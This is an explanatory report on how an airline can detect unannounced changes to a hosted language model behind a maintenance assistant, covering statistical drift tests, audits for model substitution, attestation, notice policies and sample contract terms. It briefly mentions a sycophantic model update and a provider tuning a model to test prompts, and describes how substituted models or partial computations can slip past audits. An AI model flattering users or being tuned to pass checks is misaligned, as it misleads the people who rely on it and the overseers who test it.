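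When people rely on a model's output, a snapshot is enough only if the promise to keep it unchanged covers more than the weights. For the assistant, the vendor could ask the host for a dedicated deployment with one set of files, one precision and no automatic upgrades. This should be possible with an open-weight model. The provider of a proprietary model will probably refuse to freeze its safety filters, with good reason. The airline should then either fully verify that model's output or use a different model.

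Even when mechanics verify the model's answers, running on a snapshot instead of an alias is an easy way to remove one cause of less careful checking. In principle, a mechanic who works through the fault tree independently will catch a bad answer from any model, so a model change would slow the work without creating a hazard. But the quality of checking depends partly on the model. A new version that writes more confidently or agrees more readily may lead mechanics to check less carefully, and the airline's evidence about how they check comes from the old version.

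An alias is tolerable for tasks where a wrong answer can't plausibly reach a safety decision, such as drafting a staff newsletter or translating a canteen menu. The airline gets improvements to the model without doing any work. The danger is that people find new uses for the tool. If an engineer starts pasting service bulletins into the newsletter program to get summaries, the airline is now doing safety-relevant work with a model that can change without notice.

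## Testing whether a hosted model has changed

An airline that runs its maintenance assistant on a hosted snapshot has no files to hash, so it has to judge from the model's outputs whether the snapshot has changed. The traffic detector doesn't need these tests.

Comparing two answers to the same question isn't enough to tell whether a hosted model has changed, because an unchanged model picks its words partly at random. The probabilities it assigns to words also vary, because a server processes several customers' requests together and the mix slightly alters the arithmetic.

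Two-sample testing allows for this variation. The airline stores a set of outputs on the day of approval, collects a second set later and measures the gap between them. It then calculates the p-value, which is how often a gap at least that large would occur by chance if nothing had changed. If the p-value falls below a threshold set in advance, often 5%, the airline concludes that the service has changed.

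### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one token of output. A token is the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. Before each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 41% becomes −0.89. Some services return log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, which reveal shifts that would leave most answers unchanged, such as a fall from 41% to 38% for "valve".

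The test has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, each time asking for one token and its log probabilities, and store the results. Do the same again later.
2. Average each token's log probability within each batch of ten. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. For each token, take the difference between the two averages and ignore its sign. The mean of these differences is the gap, S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i.
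4. Pool the 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten and compute the gap again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose gap is at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −3.00 in the stored batch and −0.75, −1.10 and −3.30 in the new one. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and their average, the gap, is 0.15. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits produce a gap that large, the p-value is 0.004 and chance is a poor explanation. Step 4 is a permutation test, which requires no assumption about the shape of the random variation.

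To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered model as more different than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They compared their method with a set of algebra questions and with Model Equality Testing, an earlier method by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin that compares the wording of longer answers.

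| Test | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x", for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, for 50 tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the cost difference is clear. The $0.14 a year covers one request an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A test needs ten requests, so detecting a change may take several hours. Sending all ten every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

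Small adapter changes were hard to detect with every method. In one small model, 16 steps of adapter training moved the weights over 1,000 times less than 16 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. This is a concern for the maintenance assistant, whose adapter is the part most likely to change. But the adapters in the trial were tiny and trained very gently, and a subcontractor retraining on a year of new records would probably change the weights far more. The airline can check in advance whether the test would detect an adapter change by asking the vendor to serve two known versions and running the test on both.

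The method can also miss some changes. A limit on the length of answers may leave the first token unchanged, and the letter "x" won't trigger a new filter on questions about fire extinguishers. A fault like Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025, which at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests, would affect an hourly test about once every five days and barely change the average. If the vendor sends "x" straight to the host, the test covers the model and the serving software but not the vendor's own system prompt.

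Many services don't return the necessary data. Of 710 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) that Chauvin and colleagues reached through the gateway OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Access can also disappear. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The assistant's host could probably supply log probabilities, because common serving programs such as vLLM can return them, but the airline would have to ask for them through the vendor.

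### Services that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, describes a test that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts whose two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. If the tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, the model should always write the most likely token. But when two tokens are nearly tied, small variations in the arithmetic decide between them, so the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then writes the same token every time.

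To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that give more than one answer. This search succeeded on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how long it ran and which settings it tried. The tester stores 50 answers for each border input, and later checks collect three more. An unchanged model can give the same token three times in a row by chance, which happens one time in four if two tokens are exactly equally likely. The method therefore uses five prompts, because all five would do this by chance only about one time in 1,000.

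Testing with border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. The airline would need to set the temperature and send meaningless prompts, which the mechanics' web page is unlikely to allow.

### How often to expect a change

Both methods have also run on live services. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the gap was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is much stricter than a 5% threshold, so it probably missed small changes. It still flagged 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. All but three affected open-weight models.

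Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens differed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

The border-input study monitored 53 cheaper endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, about 2.4 per endpoint-year. A changelog confirms one of them, in which the host Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

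Planners can convert these rates into probabilities. If changes arrive independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one within twelve months is 1 − e^(−λ).

| Evidence | Changes per endpoint-year | Chance of a change within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All 189 endpoints | 0.86 | 58% |
| Seven hosts, leaving out OpenAI, xAI and Azure | 1.08 | 66% |
| Fireworks alone | 2.2 | 89% |
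| OpenAI, upper limit | 0.43 | 35% |
| 53 cheaper endpoints, border inputs | 2.4 | 91% |

The study found no changes in the OpenAI row over 6.9 endpoint-years, but that doesn't prove the true rate is zero. At a rate of 0.43 changes a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time, so the data can't rule out any rate below 0.43.

The assumption of a steady rate is rough, because the 37 changes occurred on 29 endpoints. Some endpoints changed more than once, while most didn't change at all during the study. For the maintenance assistant, which runs an open-weight model at a cloud host, the second row is probably the closest guide. An airline should plan for at least one detectable change in the first year, and for the work of repeating its tests.

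### Comparing the service with a known copy

A comparison with stored outputs can't show whether the host was running the right model on the day of approval. Other tests compare the service with a trusted copy or check it for a mark that an auditor planted in advance.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a hosted model with a genuine copy run locally. The test sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy. It scores each answer by how far down the genuine model's list of likely tokens its words lie, then ranks the service's score for each prompt among the 100 local scores. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so bunched ranks indicate a different model. The test was fairly good at detecting 4-bit copies, but neither it nor its rivals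 could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral models.

Honest hosts also differ in temperature, penalties for repeated words and default prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by finding the temperature that best fits the whole batch of 200 answers. It then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model and compares this count with a limit set from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The test is therefore good at finding a few answers from another model among genuine ones, which is the mixture a gateway with failover would produce. It detected most substitutes when they supplied 10% of the answers, but almost never detected the claimed model's immediate predecessor when that model came from the developer's own platform and wrote long answers.

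*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records which tool a model chooses when several would do, such as three calendar programs. It uses these choices instead of the wording of answers because a hidden system prompt changes the wording much more. In 15 trials with unchanged weights and an added system message, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model once, the rank test eight times and Model Equality Testing ten times. This casts some doubt on an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models deviated from the genuine model, since some of those hosts may only have added a prompt.

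The remaining approach needs the provider's help before the service starts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a trusted auditor trains an adapter for each model. The adapter makes the model's reasoning summaries, the short explanations some services show beside an answer, more likely to use words from a secret set. The auditor later counts those words.

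| Test | What the tester needs | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy of the full model, and 100 requests | Flagged two live Llama services in over 95% of trials | Misses some 8-bit copies and reacts to hidden prompts |
| API-TAIL | The model's weights, and 200 requests for under $0.16 | False alarms at most 6.9% on 26 honest services | Treats lower precision as legitimate |
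| AgentProv | A trusted reference, and 1,000 requests for under $1 | Told apart all 630 pairs of different models | Accepted services that gave half their answers from a cheaper model |
| Reasoning-summary check | The provider's cooperation at set-up, and visible summaries | Caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, at 1% false alarms | Vouches for the summary, not the answer |

The results column mixes different measures, so the figures can't be used to rank the tests. The reasoning-summary check is less reliable if the provider rewrites the text. Average detection fell to 79% after a bilingual rewrite, and in the worst case a forger's summaries passed 63% of the time.

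Most of these tests are designed to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. An airline also needs to detect an edited system prompt or a switch to 4-bit weights, because either change takes the assistant out of its approved configuration even if the model is genuine. API-TAIL and AgentProv ignore non-fraudulent variation, so they are useful for tracing a fault but poor as the main alarm. The rank test could suit the assistant if the vendor supplied the adapter and the prompt, because without them the local copy would differ from the approved system from the start.

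### Choosing how often to test

A 5% threshold means that one test in 20 raises an alarm when nothing has changed. An airline that tests every hour runs 8,760 tests a year and should expect 438 false alarms, enough that the mechanics' supervisor would soon stop reading them.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the same problem on simulated monitoring streams. A test at the 5% significance level, repeated with each new observation, raised at least one false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 streams with a real change, the alarm came before the change.

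The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For hourly tests over a year, the threshold is then about 0.000006. A permutation test with ten responses on each side can't reach it. There are only 184,756 ways to split 20 responses in half, and swapping the two halves gives the same gap, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000011. Testing once a day on 24 hourly responses raises the threshold to about 0.00014, which the test can reach.

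Li uses a method that allows continuous checking. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, at each observation, bets part of it that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. A change makes the bets profitable, so the stake grows until it triggers the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes monitoring as a single running score with one limit that controls false alarms, instead of many separate tests. This approach usually responds more slowly to small changes.

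The airline should compare each new batch of responses with those it stored at approval, because the safety evidence applies to the approved configuration. The 2025 field study compared each day with the day before, which suits a search for sudden jumps across 189 services but might never flag a model that shifted slightly every week.

### Measuring errors on maintenance questions

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the assistant has become worse at finding faults. To find out, the airline has to ask it maintenance questions with known answers and count the errors.

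This takes many more questions than people expect. Suppose the approved assistant names the wrong component in 1% of cases, and the airline wants to notice a rise to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, looks only for a rise and wants an 80% chance of catching a real one. The number of cases needed on each side is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 603

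The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The two products measure the random variation in each error rate. The divisor is the square of the rise to detect, so smaller rises take many more cases. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the airline would need about 1,825 cases on each side, three times as many.

The airline's existing set of 500 past faults is too small for this purpose. The assistant got 460 of them right, an error rate of 8%. With 500 cases on each side of the comparison, the airline could reliably detect only a rise to about 13%, or five more wrong components in every 100 questions. That would be a serious deterioration, and the airline would probably miss a smaller one.

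If the airline asks the same questions each time and compares the answers question by question, it may need about half as many, provided that the old and new versions mostly fail on the same faults. It can also reduce later testing by collecting a larger baseline once. With 3,000 answers from the approved version, each later run in the 1% to 3% example would need about 475 cases instead of 603.

The same arithmetic applies to each category of fault. To detect a rise in the error rate on hydraulic faults from 1% to 3%, the airline needs about 600 hydraulic faults. A small airline may not have that many on record. It could pool records with other operators of the same aircraft type, or accept that it can detect only larger changes.

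Answers such as part numbers are easy to score automatically, but if the airline uses a hosted language model to grade free-text answers, the grader can change too. Li has the grader rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. Since the items and the human scores never change, any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores must come from the grader. When Li swapped one version of Google's Gemini for another as the grader, the method attributed the change correctly in all 60 runs.

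A cheap test and a task-level test therefore work well together. The airline could send a one-token request every hour, make one statistical decision a day on whether to raise an alarm, and run the 600 maintenance questions monthly and after any alarm. The test questions would total about 7,200 a year, compared with 10,000 from mechanics.

### Attestation and proofs of inference

All of these tests infer what the host is running from what comes out. Stronger evidence has to come from the host's own machines.

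Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. When software loads there, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker installed. The airline checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. In an ordinary attestation, the company under scrutiny signs instead of the chip.

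According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), attestation adds little delay but requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the protected environment. It also ties the service to particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). The airline also has to ask what the hash covers. If it covers the serving program but not the adapter, which the host can load later, then the adapter, the most important file in the assistant, remains unchecked.

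Verifiable inference removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed model produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but creating it takes a lot of computation because the prover has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation.

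Xia and colleagues give a proving time of close to 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion, the assistant's size. A mechanic can't wait that long, but the host could create the proofs overnight. At 27 questions a day and one pass per question, they would take about three hours. But a full answer needs many passes, and each would need its own proof unless the system can prove a whole answer at once, as some newer ones do for small models.

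The computation these checks need is falling fast. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's system, Attestable, that handles a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one chip. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of the model's layers, and its proving time depended mainly on the size of the model, not the length of the text. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, doubling the text raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. One proof can also cover many requests, so a host could issue a single proof for a whole day.

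Schemes that need less computation provide less certainty. *TensorCommitments* (2026) takes about a tenth of a second after each answer, compared with 803 seconds for a full proof. It detected 96% of altered runs, but it doesn't prove that the whole calculation was correct.

Song's design is the closest to what an airline would want from a proprietary model, because the commitment covers the number format and the hidden system prompt as well as the weights. The provider would have to publish a new commitment whenever it edited the prompt, so an unannounced edit would be detectable. The model runs at normal speed, and a separate program later proves randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Creating one proof took 450 seconds for a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for an answer and still pass. Lowering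 that tolerance to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

Attestation and proofs are available only if the host chooses to install them. Because the assistant's base model is open, there is an easier way to check it. If the vendor provides the adapter, the system prompt and the random seeds behind a sample of answers, the airline or an independent laboratory can run the same questions on its own machine and compare the answers token by token. Differences between chips will occasionally change a token, so the comparison needs a tolerance, which the laboratory sets by running the approved files on both kinds of machine. If 5% of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The airline should choose the sample after the assistant has answered, so that the host can't treat those questions differently.

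## Writing change-notification terms into contracts

An airline can learn from outside tests that its maintenance assistant has changed, often weeks later, but not who changed it or why. It depends on its contract with the vendor for that information.

*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a July 2026 guide for manufacturers from the law firm Foley, gives the example of an inspection tool that starts missing defects after a vendor updates its model. If the contract and records don't identify the model, data, software and update history, the manufacturer can't tell whether the model has drifted or an attacker has tampered with it. Foley recommends that contracts require notice of material changes before they affect production. But the vendor would usually decide which changes are material. OpenAI, for example, thought its sycophantic update to GPT-4o was too subtle to announce.

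### Three proposed triggers, tried on the maintenance assistant

Abraham and Bucknall find the same vagueness in AI regulation, where duties depend on phrases such as "substantial modification". They propose three triggers instead:

- **Capability:** a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters which requests the model refuses, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked. The provider then repeats its full safety evaluation.
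- **Behavioural drift:** answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold, for example because the model keeps to a required format less often. The provider updates its documentation.
- **Component:** the provider modifies a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, whatever the effect. The provider logs and discloses the change within a fixed time.

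Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. In the table, the assumed capability trigger is a fall of three percentage points in the assistant's score on past faults.

| Change to the assistant | Capability | Drift | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor deletes the prompt line that asks for manual citations | No | Yes, if the test looks for citations | Yes |
| The host switches from 16-bit to 4-bit weights | No, if the score falls from 460 to 455 out of 500 | Perhaps | Not listed |
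| The subcontractor retrains the adapter | Only if the score falls far enough | Probably | Not listed |
| The gateway starts using a second host | Only if the score falls far enough | Perhaps | Yes, as routing |
| A fault misdirects 0.8% of requests | No | Unlikely | No, since nobody meant to change anything |

The component trigger is the most useful to an airline because it doesn't depend on anyone measuring an effect. But its list of components leaves out numerical precision and adapters, which Abraham and Bucknall treat as changes to the model itself. The switch to 4-bit precision in the earlier example changed 35 answers, yet it might not trigger a notification. An airline should add every file and setting in the approved configuration to the list.

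The proposal also lets a provider disclose a component change after making it, but the airline needs to know beforehand. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to the test prompts while its other answers drift. The airline should keep some of its past faults private, or the subcontractor might train the next adapter on them.

### Which changes need notice, and how much

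The notice period should match the work a change causes. Suppose the subcontractor retrains the adapter. The airline needs about a week to run its 600 test questions, a week for engineers to examine the changed answers, and two weeks for corrections and a second run. If the people who approve changes meet only once a month, approval could add another four weeks, for a total of about eight. A reasonable minimum is therefore 60 days. An edit to the prompt might need only the first two steps and a manager's decision.

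| Layer | Changes that need notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Base model, adapter and its scaling, numerical precision | 60 days |
| System | Prompt, filters, tokenizer, generation settings, serving software, documents the assistant can search | 15 days |
| Route | Gateway, host, region, type of chip, any subcontractor that can alter answers | 60 days |
| Surface | New functions, the layout of answers, settings that the airline's tests use | 15 days |
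| Whole service | Retirement of the model or closure of the service | 6 months |

The entry about test settings has a recent precedent. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. An airline that monitored a Claude model with border inputs, which need a temperature of zero, could become unable to run its test even if the model stayed the same.

### What providers and clouds promise

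Published policies deal mainly with retirement, when a model version stops working. The table compares OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, Microsoft's Azure policy and two pages on Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones.

| Provider and date of policy | Notice before retirement | How long a version lasts | What happens at retirement | Exceptions |
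|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 November 2026 | 6 months; 3 for specialised models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | No minimum stated | Requests fail | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic, 3 December 2026 | 60 days | "Not sooner than" dates, typically a year after release | Requests fail | Bedrock and the service that Google manages set their own dates |
| Google, 1 June 2026 | "Advance notice", with no number of days | Earliest dates, about 12 to 16 months after release for recent stable models | Requests fail | Previews can end within four months |
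| Microsoft Azure, 18 May 2026 | 60 days; 30 for previews | 18 months, or 12 for some models | Standard deployments move to a new model unless the customer opts out | Emergency retirement for security or compliance |
| AWS Bedrock, newer models, 14 November 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, as the model's card states | An earliest date on the card, where there is one | Requests fail | GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's terms |
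| AWS Bedrock, older models, 4 November 2026 | 6 months | At least 12 months | Requests fail | Prices may rise after 3 months' notice |

Google's terms have probably changed since June. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer mentions Google's notice that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October. Google can also postpone retirement dates. On 14 September, it announced in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* that an image model would retire in March 2027 instead of on 2 October 2026, too late to help customers who had already rushed to replace it.

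None of these policies gives customers a right to advance notice of a new filter, system prompt or routing rule. Microsoft comes closest, committing to fixed weights and interfaces for generally available models and to security patches that don't affect outputs. But a customer would have to test the service to find out whether a patch had changed its outputs.

Providers also give less notice than their own policies set out. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although its general rule is six, and OpenAI gave no reason alongside the dates. A complaint on OpenAI's community forum describes the shutdown as coming "without required notice". AWS promises six months, but it lists Claude 3 Haiku as entering its notice period in three Asian regions on 10 October and ending there on 13 November,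 34 days later. An airline therefore needs a notice period written into its contract, with a consequence if the vendor misses it.

Retirement dates also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, but Bedrock plans to keep it until 8 April 2027. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the date Claude Opus 4 would leave the company's data platform, six weeks before Anthropic retired the model. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives customers 14 days' notice of a retirement. GitHub (2026) closed its entire model service on 30 July, 29 days after giving notice.

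Hosts retire open-weight models too. Bedrock will drop Mistral 7B Instruct, a model of the assistant's size, on 30 March 2027. The vendor could still run the model's files elsewhere, but the airline would have to test the new host.

Each company in the chain also uses up some of the notice period. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. A vendor that took two weeks to tell its customers would have left them 46 days, including Christmas. Anthropic also advises customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves instead of waiting for an email. The vendor therefore has to monitor its suppliers' pages, and it needs longer notice from them than it promises to the airline.

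### Automatic upgrades, parallel access and rollback

From 19 November 2026, Databricks planned to redirect requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This keeps customers' software working, but where people rely on the model, an error would be safer than an untested replacement. Azure offers customers three settings for standard deployments: upgrade when a new default appears, upgrade only when the current model is retired, or never upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement. Microsoft advises companies to upgrade manually, with explicit certification, for high-risk and regulated uses. The assistant's vendor should choose the setting that never upgrades.

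The airline also needs to compare the old and new versions before it switches, which isn't always possible. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from Azure's standard regional service and moved those deployments to GPT-5.1. Until then, that service hadn't offered GPT-5.1 in any of the eight regions, so customers had to try it through another type of deployment. The customer in the Google forum had a similar problem because its data had to stay in Canada, but the recommended replacements appeared to run only on global, US and EU endpoints.

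Rollback means returning to the previous version, so the vendor has to keep that version available long enough for the airline to find a problem. The airline's monthly run of 600 questions has an 80% chance of catching a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3%, and two runs with different questions would have a 96% chance. The vendor should therefore keep the old version for about 90 days after a change, which allows for two runs and leaves time to act.

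On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a model during its notice period if they haven't used it for 15 days. A vendor that keeps an old version there only as a backup could therefore lose access to it. Sending the hourly one-token test to both versions would keep the old one active.

### What electronics suppliers put in a change notice

Makers of electronic parts have sent product change notices for decades, and avionics companies know them well. Under the industry standard J-STD-046, a supplier tells customers about a major change at least 90 days before it ships the changed part. A change is major if it affects the part's form, fit, function or reliability. The notice describes the change, the reason, the expected effect, the test data and how to tell the new part from the old one. If a customer does not acknowledge the notice within 30 days, the change counts as accepted.

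Most of this carries over to AI models, with two exceptions. "Form, fit and function" is a poor test for a model, because a new adapter can take the same questions, return the same kind of answer and do the same job, but still diagnose hydraulic faults worse. Silence should count as refusal, because a notice could easily sit unread in the inbox of someone who has left the airline.

A notice about the assistant should identify the old and new versions by hash. It should also include the vendor's answer to every test question for both versions, the date and time of the switch, and the last day the airline can go back to the old version.

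A companion standard, J-STD-048, covers parts that a supplier stops making. It gives customers at least six months to place a last order and twelve to receive it. Avionics makers use this period to buy enough parts for the remaining life of a product. The airline can do something similar for the assistant by obtaining copies of the base model, the adapter and the prompt, though this isn't possible with a proprietary hosted model.

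### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on them, and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, design, input and output formats, and training data, and what a developer needs to integrate it. This duty has applied since August 2025. Article 2(2) exempts aviation products from most of the Act, but it does so by limiting the rules for high-risk systems and doesn't mention models. On a plain reading, a provider therefore owes this documentation to a vendor even if the vendor's product is for aviation.

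Article 53 still does little for the airline with the maintenance assistant. The documentation goes to the vendor that builds the system, and the airline sees it only if the vendor agrees. The article requires no advance notice, so a provider could update the documentation on the day of the change. It also exempts models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they pose systemic risk. The assistant's base model is probably exempt if its licence is truly open. The subcontractor probably has no such duty either, because the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and training an adapter uses far less.

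Paragraph 4 of Article 25, on written agreements with suppliers, doesn't apply to aviation products. Neither do the paragraphs that make a company the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose. But the Act classes systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk in any industry, so an airline that started using the assistant to rate its mechanics could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with the duties that follow. The contract should rule this use out.

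In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI purchasing, M-25-22, calls for contract terms that require vendors to notify an agency before adding new AI features or components to a system it has bought. The memorandum applies to federal agencies, not private airlines, and sets no standard number of days' notice. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard AI clause. An airline that wants to cite the clause as a model should first check whether the agency has adopted it and in what form. For now, airlines on both sides of the Atlantic have to negotiate their own notice periods.

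### Sample terms for the maintenance assistant

These invented terms show the substance. A lawyer would have to fit them to the governing law.

1. **Approved configuration.** The vendor shall run the service only with the files, settings, companies and regions in Annex A, which gives the hash of each file.
2. **Planned changes.** The vendor shall give written notice six months before it retires the service or any model in it, 60 days before it changes the base model, adapter, precision, route or any company on the route, and 15 days before it changes anything else in Annex A or the layout of answers.
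3. **Content.** Each notice shall identify the old and new versions, explain the reason, and include both versions' answers to the agreed test questions.
4. **Consent.** The vendor shall not apply a planned change to the airline's service until the airline accepts it in writing.
5. **Parallel access and rollback.** The airline may use both versions from the date of the notice until 90 days after the change.
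6. **No substitution.** If the approved configuration is unavailable, the service shall return an error.
7. **Urgent changes.** The vendor may fix a security flaw at once. It shall notify the airline within 24 hours, and the service shall warn every user until the airline accepts the change.
8. **Faults.** The vendor shall notify the airline within one working day of starting to investigate a fault that may have affected answers, and shall later identify those answers.
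9. **Records.** The vendor shall log the version and route of every answer and keep the log for as long as the airline keeps the related maintenance record.
10. **Testing and audit.** The airline may test the service at any time and share the results with its aviation authority. An independent assessor may inspect the configuration, route and logs once a year.
11. **Suppliers.** The vendor shall bind every company that can alter answers to equivalent terms, with enough extra notice for the vendor to meet its own deadlines. It shall name any company that refuses before the airline signs.
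12. **Exit.** If the vendor breaks clause 2, 4 or 6, the airline may leave without penalty and take copies of the adapter, the prompt and the base model.

Foley suggests audit and cooperation rights if inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure. Clause 10 goes further because an airline wants to find the inaccuracy before the failure. The clause also needs to permit testing explicitly. Abraham and Bucknall report that the terms of the host Together AI ban "competitive analysis or benchmarking". They add that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. An airline isn't a competitor, but its safety tests shouldn't depend on how a host interprets its own terms.

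| What changes | Clause that should catch it | Where it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor removes the citation line from the prompt | 2 and 4 | An employee edits the prompt without telling the contract manager |
| The subcontractor replaces the adapter | 2, 3 and 11 | The new file has the old name and nobody compares hashes |
| The host moves to 4-bit weights | 2 and 11 | The host refuses to be bound |
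| The gateway falls back on another company's model | 6 | Someone adds an emergency route during an outage |
| A provider adds a safety filter overnight | 7 and 11 | The provider doesn't tell the vendor |
| A hidden fault like Anthropic's in August 2025 | 8, helped by the airline's tests under 10 | Nobody has noticed the fault, so the deadline hasn't started |
| A government orders a model withdrawn | None in advance; 12 helps if the airline has copies | The model is proprietary, so there are no files to copy |

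The vendor's own signature on a log is also weak evidence in a dispute. Foley warns that self-attestation may not be enough for litigation or a regulator's examination, and that the value of these records depends on terms for accuracy, updating, retention and independent checks. This is another reason to include the assessor in clause 10.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

If an attacker finds a way to make the assistant reveal another airline's maintenance records, the vendor can't leave the flaw open for 15 days while its customers run their tests, and airlines shouldn't want it to. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to act faster in such cases.

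Clause 7 lets the vendor make the fix but stops the airline from relying on the changed system. Until the airline has rerun its questions, mechanics either work through the fault tree first or do without the assistant. At 27 questions a day, a three-day suspension affects about 80 questions, which is inconvenient but not hazardous. The notice has to include only which part changed and when, not a description of the flaw. Many fixes, such as a repair to the login page, don't change anything in Annex A, so they need no suspension.

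A vendor might label every change urgent. The contract can require a written reason for each urgent change and let the airline end the contract if there are more than, say, three in a year.

### Buyers too small to negotiate

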